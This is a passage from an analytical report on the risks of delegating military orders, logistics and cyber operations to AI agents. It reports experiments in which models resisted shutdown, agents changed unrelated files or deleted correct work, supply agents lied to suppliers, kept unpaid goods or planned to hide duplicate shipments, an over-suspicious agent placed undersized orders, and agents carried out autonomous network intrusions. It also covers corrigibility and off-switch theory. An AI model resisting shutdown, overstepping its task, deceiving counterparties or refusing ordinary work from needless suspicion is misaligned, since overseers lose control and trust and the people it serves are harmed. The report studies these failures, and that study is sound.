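| It trusts its own evidence over the operator | Belief resistance | Mainly argued; related tests point both ways |
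| Small permitted acts add up to an irreversible one | Commitment irreversibility | Argued |
| The operator's picture of it goes stale | State divergence | Observed in coding agents, in single cases |
| Agents cut one another off | Cascade severance | Argued; experiments show the opposite problem |

### Misread orders

An agent's interpretation of an order can shift as it reasons. Suppose an officer tells a surveillance agent to watch a bridge until the convoy is across. The agent sees the lead vehicle reach the far bank, counts the convoy as across and sends its drone elsewhere, which it has permission to do, while thirty trucks are still waiting. Sahoo adds that an enemy can steer the agent's interpretation with false reports or planted text, even though the order is genuine.

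Coding agents sometimes misread plain requests. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes a session in which a user asked an agent to edit a README file, the text that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents stay within the boundaries of a task. On file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs, and agents that overstepped often still appeared to have completed the task. These are the worst results, not averages, and some agents may have understood the request but done too much. The same models also behaved very differently in different scaffolds, so a force that tests a model in one scaffold can't assume it will interpret orders the same way in another.

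### Corrections that change little

An agent usually fits a correction into its existing plan. In a hypothetical case, an officer tells a transport agent to stop relying on the northern road. The agent acknowledges the order and sends the next trucks south, but leaves its fuel stocks in the north. A day later the southern trucks run low on fuel, and the agent sends them north to refuel.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found something very similar in a simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, they had agents manage a fund in an invented stock market, with instructions to favour low-emission companies for 32 rounds and then switch to maximising profit. In the hardest version, newer models took over from a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, ten rounds after the switch. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission shares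 they already held, although the instructions covered the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten rounds.

The switch was part of the original instructions, so it differed somewhat from a correction by an operator. The models also date from 2025, and resistance to drift seems to be improving. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) had found that every agent tested tended to drift from its goal over long tasks and under pressure. In Menon and colleagues' basic test, all the models except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal of profit through 30 rounds of pressure to abandon it, with only minor fluctuations.

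Agents can still mishandle corrections made during a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents to add to, revise or withdraw part of a request, and even capable agents often continued with assumptions from before the change. Corrections may not carry over to later tasks either. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a memory system for storing what users told them, and the agents still violated 57.5% of applicable preferences.

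These experiments don't establish why a correction failed. The agent may have lost track of it or been unable to carry it out. The commander is no better off in either case, but clearer instructions might help with the first problem and would do little for the second.

A correction can also seem to work for a while. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects misbehaving coding agents and gives them guidance. Its trial counted an agent as recovered if the fault did not recur for 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that success on the whole task and recurrence in later runs need to be measured separately. The transport agent would probably have passed a 15-step check, since its trucks went south at first.

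### Evidence over orders

Sahoo's belief resistance starts with an agent that has built up its own picture of events. Suppose a route-planning agent has read twelve reports that a bridge is down. An engineer at the bridge says it is open, and the commander orders convoys to use it. The agent keeps planning detours because it gives twelve reports more weight than one, though all twelve may repeat the same patrol's mistake.

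Some tests on language models suggest such stubbornness is possible. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, a second model that could see the right answer explained the error without revealing it. Scores rose but levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. The researchers ruled out overconfidence as the cause, which counts somewhat against Sahoo's explanation. However, they tested question answering rather than agents at work.

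*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models were more likely to flag and reject a false claim when it was labelled as coming from outside than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. An agent may therefore be less likely to correct its own mistaken conclusion than to reject a false report.

But agents can also give in to pressure too easily. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 14 recent models complete or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a problem. The agents could not check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one example, an agent recognised that deleting a security certificate's settings would take down a secure website, and deleted them anyway. Stronger models often did damage after finding evidence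 that the work was correct. Pressure from someone in authority was among the riskiest conditions, which is a concern for hierarchical organisations.

Sahoo wants an agent to defer whenever an operator explicitly overrides its assessment, unless that would break a fixed safety constraint. Deferring makes sense when the operator clearly orders the agent to use a particular bridge. It is riskier when the operator vaguely complains that the agent's route caused a delay, because the agent may change a route that was fine. The agent should ask what went wrong before changing anything.

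### Small acts that add up

The ten alternator orders that emptied a depot are an example of what Sahoo calls commitment irreversibility. It can also arise from acts of different kinds. An agent preparing a river crossing might book the only ferry, release the reserve drivers and move the fuel to the near bank. An officer could reverse any one of these steps within an hour, but reversing all three would take so long that the brigade could no longer cross anywhere else.

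Sahoo argues that this failure can happen but does not test it. An experiment is hardly needed to show that it is possible, but would be needed to measure how often it occurs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports a loosely related problem, in which agents overused some resource in as many as 14.5% of file-management runs.

### An operator who falls behind

During a long task, an operator's understanding of the agent can become so outdated that a correction no longer makes sense. An officer starting the morning shift might tell a planning agent to "go back to the original route". But the agent has replanned twice overnight, and another unit has since closed a village on the route the officer remembers. The agent has to guess which route the officer means.

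People who use coding agents report milder versions of this. In *SWE-chat*, an agent announced a successful fix, and the user had to send a screenshot to show that the feature was still broken. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 named losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey records worries and preferences, so it can't show how much understanding these users had lost. Users of coding agents can check the program themselves, but a commander may have only the agent's reports about a depot hundreds of miles away.

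### Agents that cut one another off

Cascade severance begins when one agent in a group behaves oddly, perhaps because an enemy has fed it false data. The others become more defensive and resist correction. This makes them look compromised too, and the reaction spreads. For example, six agents might be watching a stretch of coast when one sends a false alarm and the others stop accepting its messages. They then miss a genuine order to stand down because headquarters sent it through that agent.

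This is only an argument so far, and experiments have found nearly the opposite fault in groups of agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six common frameworks for running agents together and showed that a single planted error could lead to widespread failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent typically accepts a flawed result from another agent where a human colleague might question it. Menon and colleagues found a similar weakness at handovers, where two models that had kept to the profit goal when working alone abandoned it after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face to help their "peers" also fit this pattern better than Sahoo's.

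Attempts to fix excessive trust could still cause the failure Sahoo describes. One defence is to isolate any agent that seems compromised, but *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* warns that controls that block messages or participants depend on assessments that can be wrong. If every agent can isolate every other, a few false alarms could break up the group. Sahoo would have agents report odd behaviour to the operator, who then decides whether the group should become more defensive. This seems right, provided the report can reach the operator without passing through the suspect agent.

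### How new are these failures?

Several well-known accidents suggest that Sahoo goes too far in finding no counterpart in older automation for four of the six failures.

In January 1992, an Air Inter airliner flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew most likely entered a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, so the autopilot followed a valid command that the crew didn't intend.

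Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pitched too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each aircraft triggered the software on two flights. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again seconds later. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software's behaviour resembled belief resistance combined with correction absorption, although it had no beliefs and made no plans.

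Older systems have also left their operators with badly outdated information. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in June 1995 because its satellite navigation had lost its signal and was estimating the ship's position, which the crew did not notice for more than a day.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is a rough parallel to cascade severance. Lines and generators across the north-eastern United States and Ontario disconnected automatically to avoid damage, as much of this equipment was designed to do. Each disconnection put more strain on the rest of the grid, so more equipment disconnected, and about 50 million people lost power.

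Sahoo's argument about causes is stronger. The autopilot's number had two possible meanings, both in the manual, whereas nobody can list every way a language model might interpret an order. The Boeing software repeated the same action, while an agent that replans may resume its earlier course of action by a different method. But for the person trying to regain control, the experience can be much the same. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that, by this definition, loss of control has long been possible and does not require superintelligence. Armed forces can therefore learn much from accident investigations in aviation and shipping, even though the fixes will often differ.

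### Corrigibility

Whether a machine will accept correction is also a question in AI theory. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets at least these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
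4. It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

Sahoo regards correction absorption as the form this problem takes in operations. Soares and colleagues study an agent that maximises a score, which gives it an incentive to avoid shutdown because it usually scores more if it keeps working. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose it expects ten points from finishing its task. If shutdown earns two points, it gains by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown earns twenty, it gains by alarming people so that they press it. Equal rewards remove both incentives in the simplest case, but Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

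Today's language models do not follow such a formula, so their behaviour has to be tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions included an order to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

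Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI might resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since the experiment involved a single harmless task and the problem lay largely with one model. That criticism is reasonable, but a commander has the narrower concern of whether an agent will stop when told to. For that purpose, it is worrying that the result depended so much on the wording of the instruction.

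### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent has a reason to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once, tell a human and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. A human who always chooses correctly blocks only harmful actions, so the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

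In an invented example, an agent can send a fuel convoy along a short road or keep it at the depot. The road has a 0.8 probability of being clear and a 0.2 probability of being mined. The trip is worth +10 if the road is clear and -20 if it is mined, and staying at the depot is worth 0.

- **Acting at once** is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-20) = 4.
- **Deferring to a perfect overseer** is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the overseer stops the convoy whenever the road is mined.
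- **Deferring to an overseer who errs** is worth less. If the overseer wrongly stops a safe convoy with probability q, and wrongly allows a dangerous one with the same probability, the value is 0.8 × (1 - q) × 10 + 0.2 × q × (-20) = 8 - 12q.

Deferring is therefore better than acting at once only while 8 - 12q is greater than 4, which means while q is below 1/3.

| Overseer's error rate (q) | Value of deferring | Better choice |
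|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Defer |
| 10% | 6.8 | Defer |
| 25% | 5 | Defer |
| 1/3 | 4 | No difference |
| 40% | 3.2 | Act at once |

The agent has to estimate q and may get it wrong. Suppose the officer errs 10% of the time, but the agent estimates 40% after seeing a few bad decisions. It will send the convoy without asking, which serves the officer well by its own calculation but gives up 2.8 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The danger in a military setting is that an agent treats a tired or poorly informed officer the same way.

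The agent's willingness to defer also depends on its confidence in its own plan. If false reports convince it that the road has a 0.95 probability of being clear, acting at once appears to be worth 8.5, and deferring looks better only if the overseer errs less than about 9.5% of the time. An enemy could therefore make the agent less willing to defer without touching its controls. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off when it is too certain what that human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn designers against giving an agent too little confidence, because it would then be of little use.

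The convoy example leaves out several things that matter in the field. It assumes that waiting loses no points. If a delay loses 2 points, deferring is worthwhile only while q is below 1/6. The example also assumes that the overseer is equally likely to err on every decision, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs less often when more is at stake. The agent in their model can learn about the objective only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

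The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Running new-system code on the old system crashes the computer, but the opposite mistake does little harm. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair averages 1 point. If it runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, they average 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational human, the best policy can involve acting without asking. Giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less, so a better display may not solve the problem.

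Soares and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty about its goal is enough to make an agent accept correction. The agent may still resist if its programmers made a mistake in how it learns that goal. For instance, an agent that infers what commanders want from thousands of past orders might discount a new order because it contradicts the earlier ones.

Language-model agents do not necessarily calculate expected values, and whether they defer depends largely on training and instructions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) perhaps describes them better, because its agent learns over many decisions when to ask and when to act. The convoy calculation is still a useful warning about any agent whose willingness to defer depends on how reliable it thinks its operator is.

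Sahoo also wants enforcement outside the agent, which would hold the convoy until an officer approved, whatever the agent concluded about the officer. But such enforcement would still have allowed the surveillance agent to move its drone away from the bridge early.

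## What are the risks of delegating logistics?

The main risk is that a supply agent makes ordinary-looking mistakes that nobody notices until a unit runs short. An enemy can also cause such mistakes by falsifying the records the agent relies on. Armed forces want AI to help forecast demand, order parts, schedule maintenance and route supplies. In the programmes they have described publicly, the software mostly produces predictions or drafts, and people act on them.

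### What armed forces are delegating

Army Materiel Command, which supplies and maintains the US Army's equipment, is introducing two apps for soldiers. ParaLine speeds up stocktaking by replacing manual data entry with scanning. CheckMate guides soldiers through maintenance checks, uses AI to diagnose faults and lets them order parts from the field, according to the U.S. Army's *5 ways AMC is transforming how the Army sustains the fight*.

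The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) manages the armed forces' global supply chain. GovCIO Media's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that the agency has forecasting tools for fuel and military clothing, and that its chief information officer wants AI to change procurement, finance and personnel work too. The agency has told staff that AI agents will take over routine manual processes, which is also the aim of the DoD's Enterprise Agents project.

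| System | Task | Does it recommend or execute? |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate (Army) | Maintenance checks, fault-finding, parts | Suggests the fault; soldiers can then order the part |
| ParaLine (Army) | Stocktaking | Records what soldiers scan |
| Condition-Based Maintenance Plus (DoD) | Predicting failures from sensor data | Forecasts; maintainers replace the part |
| Petroleum planning tools (DLA) | Fuel needs and possible disruptions | Forecasts and helps staff plan |
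| Clothing supply tool (DLA) | Demand and early signs of shortfalls | Forecasts |
| Contracting tools (Army) | Documents for purchases | Draft; a person moves the files into the contract system |

The U.S. Army's contracting tools show how a system can move from recommending towards executing without anyone changing the AI. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* reports that users currently download the drafts and transfer them by hand, but the developers want the tools to fill in the contract system directly. That would save time, but it would also remove a chance for someone to notice a wrong quantity.

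### Why supply work looks safe

An officer looking for a low-risk first job for an AI agent might understandably choose the parts store. A supply agent fires no weapons, businesses use similar software every day, and a clerk can cancel most of the orders it places.

But supply mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. If an agent orders too few brake pads, the error has no effect until the shelf is empty, and by then the next delivery may be weeks away. Stocks are also shared, so the units that run short may not be the ones whose agent made the mistake, as with the depot that lost all its alternators.

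Orders also reveal information. A brigade that suddenly asks for winter tyres and bridging equipment tells its suppliers something about its plans. Even letting the spare-parts agent ask for prices carries this risk, because a request sent to thirty companies gives the information to all of them.

Some misdirected deliveries can't be corrected in time. If an ammunition convoy drives four hours in the wrong direction, it needs another four hours to return before it can set out again. The database entry takes a second to fix, but the guns may need the shells that evening. Military planners take such failures seriously. A Defense Logistics Agency article of February 2026 quotes RAND's judgement that Russia's failures in Ukraine "were due to poor planning".

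### Forty steps in a row

Suppose an agent restocks a brigade from eight suppliers. For each supplier, it checks what the brigade needs, finds the part number, chooses a quantity, compares prices and places the order, for a total of 40 steps. If every step has a 99% chance of success and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 succeed is 0.99^40, or about 67%.

| Success at each step | All 40 steps succeed |
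|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

In this job, a mistake with one supplier doesn't affect the other orders. Each five-step order has a 95% chance of being right, so on average 7.6 of the eight orders will be right. The 67% figure matters more when later steps build on earlier ones, for example when a convoy's load, route and escort all depend on one estimate of fuel use.

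Errors are independent if an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Agents' errors are probably often not independent. An agent that reads "box of 12" as a single item is likely to do it in every order. In the extreme case, 1% of jobs go wrong at every step and the other 99% are flawless. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole job, compared with 67% if errors were independent. However, when a job fails, all eight orders are wrong together, and other brigades whose agents run on the same model may fail too, as Nichols warns. METR's results for GPT-5, which always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others, suggest that real errors cluster.

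If a check catches 90% of the agent's errors and the agent corrects them, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of completing the whole job without error rises from 67% to 96%. If the check catches only half, the chance is 82%. The check must detect errors that the agent missed. A second copy of the same model may also misread "box of 12", but a simple rule that compares each order with last month's consumption would probably flag the error.

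### Agents that run shops

Researchers have tested long chains of supply decisions in simulated vending businesses. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran one vending machine, buying stock by email and instructing a second agent that stood in for the person who fills the machine. Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent starts with $500 and must handle late deliveries, dishonest or bankrupt suppliers and customers who want refunds. Its score is its final bank balance.

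In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,900 less than the older Opus 5, so a unit that upgraded its model could end up with a worse supply agent. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check on them.

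Agents have struggled more in real shops, although the published trials used older models. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, revised the instructions and added tools, but added no new safeguards. The shop did better with honest customers and suppliers. In a related trial at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices in December 2025, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and spent all its money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

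A newer simulation, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), has more in common with military supply. An agent manages 20 machines that share one warehouse. Orders take three days to arrive, every visit to a machine costs money, and stock expires. Demand is based on sales records from real machines, and each run lasts 180 simulated days.

All five of the recent models tested made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a conventional stock-control program, which sets targets from the past 30 days of sales. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the program and between 92,000 and 148,000 for the other four models.

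Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other model. Yet its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days it was responsible for them, often while the warehouse held the missing products. A headquarters that looked only at total stock and waste would have thought the model was doing well.

Some agents also failed to learn from rejected orders. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. The software rejected this, and the agent corrected the plan. Five days later it made the same four requests and had to correct them again. The arithmetic above would count both episodes as successful recoveries. Shi and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not estimate how often it happens. They ran each model only three times, in a single simulated world.

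### The beer game

Supply chains also have a problem that no single shop can reproduce. In the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s, four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player orders from the next player up the chain, seeing only their own stock and orders. Deliveries typically take two weeks.

Suppose customers have been buying four crates of beer a week and start buying eight. The retailer orders eight, plus four more to rebuild its stock, which makes 12. The wholesaler's orders have risen by eight, so it orders 12 plus another eight, which makes 20. The distributor does the same and orders 36. Demand has doubled, but orders to the factory are nine times what they were, and a few weeks later every business in the chain has too much stock. This growth of small changes along the chain is called the bullwhip effect. Requests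 for fuel or shells that pass from company to battalion to brigade could grow in the same way.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with language-model agents and ran each model 30 times under identical conditions. The variation in the table is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost.

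| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The orders varied least at the retailer and most at the distributor and factory, and the spread grew over time. The variation persisted even when customers bought exactly four crates every week, so the agents' own decisions caused it. This is another way errors depend on one another, because an odd order in week three changes the stocks every agent sees in week six.

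Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that repetition could not make up for the models' lack of a sound ordering policy. A hard budget limit worked better. It prevented huge panic orders and cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Training also helped a great deal when the agents learned from results across the whole chain, but coordination did not recover when each agent trained only on its own costs. This matters for brigades that share a depot, since each would naturally want an agent that protects its own stock.

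Sharing more information does not reliably steady agents' orders either. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts Croson and Donohue's 2006 finding that people's orders swung less when every player could see everyone's stocks. For the agents, seeing stock figures helped little and often made the swings worse, while seeing current customer demand helped every model. A dashboard designed for human logisticians may therefore be unsuitable for an agent.

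All these tests leave out much of military supply, including attacks on warehouses, blocked roads and tenfold jumps in demand when an offensive begins. Their scoring also differs from what military supply needs, because an empty vending machine loses a few sales, while an artillery battery without shells may lose its position. A good quartermaster keeps reserves that may never be used, and most of these scores would count them as a cost.

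### Deceiving a supply agent

An enemy can disrupt an agent's ordering with a false number alone, without planting an instruction as in a prompt injection. Suppose a workshop uses 12 alternators a week and new ones take two weeks to arrive. Its agent reorders when the stock falls to 40, which covers the 24 needed before delivery and leaves 16 in reserve. An intruder adds 30 alternators to the stock record, so the agent now reorders when only ten are left. They last about six days, and the workshop then has none for eight. Every step the agent took was correct given the record, so a policy enforcement point would not have caught the problem, and someone has to count the physical stock to find the error.

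Supplier data is open to the same kind of attack. An enemy could falsify a delivery time so that an agent waits for parts that will never come, or set up a company that offers attractive prices but never delivers. Commercial models have fallen for similar tricks in simulation. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Claude Opus 4.8, released this May, also fell for scam suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

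Too much suspicion also costs money. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November. The model recognised the test and recalled the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions, and it placed orders too small to get the wholesale discount. A military agent this wary might treat a genuine emergency request as a trick.

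An enemy can also study the patterns in an agent's decisions. If an agent sends fuel forward whenever a unit has less than two days' supply, anyone who watches the lorries can estimate how much fuel the unit is burning. An enemy who wants to draw a convoy onto a certain road could destroy some of the unit's fuel. People follow patterns too, but if the agent uses a commercial model, an enemy might be able to buy a copy and rehearse against it. Varying departure times and routes at random would help, but would make deliveries somewhat less efficient.

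Supply agents may also deceive others. In Andon Labs' September tests, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. These agents were told to maximise profit and were judged only on that, so an agent with a different goal might behave better.

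Still, a brigade's agent told to keep vehicles running has a similar reason to exaggerate its needs when parts are scarce, and to say nothing if the depot sends too many. Depot managers already see people do this, and when every unit inflates its requests, the depot can't tell which ones are really short. Honesty doesn't have to make an agent less effective, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest score and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

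### The case for delegation

People are not very good at this work either. Long and colleagues compared their agents with more than 100 students in 12 groups who had played the beer game under the same conditions. Without any special adjustment, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% below the students' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% below. These percentages imply that an average student team had costs of roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so GPT-5 mini's costs in its worst run were higher than a typical team's, while Qwen's were far lower even in its worst run. Earlier research suggests that experienced managers do about as well as students.

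Manual work is also slow. The Army says ParaLine cuts inventory time by 80% in some cases and helps replace weeks of typing. An out-of-date stock figure can mislead a commander as badly as a wrong one. Olsen (2026), in *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, notes that Army doctrine now calls for resupplying units before they have to ask. Staff who collect reports by hand would struggle to do that for scattered units in wartime. None of this shows that agents make fewer mistakes than military supply clerks, which would require counting the clerks' errors as carefully as researchers count the agents'.

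The AutoVend results suggest dividing the work between a conventional program and an agent. The program is cheap to run and predictable, and it chose quantities better than every agent except GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the five tested. An agent could read a workshop's message explaining why it needs twice as many filters next month, which the program cannot do, and pass the new estimate to the program. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is a reason to revisit this division as models improve, preferably after a trial in which someone tries to mislead the models.

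## What are the risks of delegating cyber operations?

An agent that defends a network may cut off friendly systems by mistake, and one that attacks may damage computers its commander did not intend to target. Armed forces still have a stronger reason to delegate cyber operations than supply work, because a cyberattack can move faster than people can approve responses to it.

### Why speed favours autonomy

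US Cyber Command, which runs the DoD's operations in cyberspace, asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027. The command said in its budget documents that it needs to respond to threats faster than human operators alone can, Matishak reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber, said in August that AI agents cut the time for scouting and writing attacks from months or years to "minutes and seconds", according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*.

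By a rough calculation, an attack that calls for 200 decisions an hour (such as blocking an address, locking an account or isolating a computer) would fully occupy ten people if each decision took three minutes to check. The Vanguard USA reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, is planning for thousands of autonomous attacks.

Whole attacks still take longer than Hensley's phrase suggests. In tests AISI published in December, the faster of two successful models needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over a simulated company network. Some steps would have been too quick for a person to stop, but a team that noticed the intrusion would have had time to decide on drastic measures, such as shutting down a server.

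Speed is also a weaker reason to delegate offensive operations. An attacker chooses when to start and can spend weeks on planning and approvals. Speed matters more once the agent is inside the target's network, where defenders may remove it at any moment.

### What agents can do

In 2016, DARPA, the DoD's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found, repaired and exploited software flaws without human help. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the programs handled only file formats and types of flaw fixed in advance, and did not adapt to ordinary software. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in another contest against human hackers.

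DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, added language models and used real open-source software. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. This was defensive work on source code, so it provides little evidence of how an agent would behave on a live network.

Three months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyberattack, but people still made the most important decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. They chose the targets and approved the move from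 scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take.

Claude sometimes reported having passwords that did not work, so its users had to check its results. The estimates are Anthropic's own, and security researchers complained that the company had not released the technical details needed to verify them.

AISI's simulated attacks show more clearly what models can do without human direction. In each test, the model has to take over a simulated network called a cyber range.

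| Range and date of report | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
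| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

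AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the rise from three takeovers to six came from a later version of the same model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the disagreement about how good the model was to the existence of two versions. A military unit that approves an agent after testing it should therefore record which version it tested, because the name alone may not identify the version.

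Zero Energy is harder. It simulates a company with sensitive commercial research, stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only a goal, then did their own security research and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because larger budgets or human help could improve them. But several conditions favoured the models. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let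 the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The results therefore set a minimum for the models' skill at this kind of problem, but not for their chance of success against a defended network.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar distinction. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

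### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of using them responsibly. They call the gap a "control deficit" and describe four problems that feed one another:

1. Agents are hard to understand and easy to manipulate, so operators cannot predict their failures and do not trust them.
2. Low trust delays deployment. The people who write the rules then have little experience to work from, and may make them too strict or too loose.
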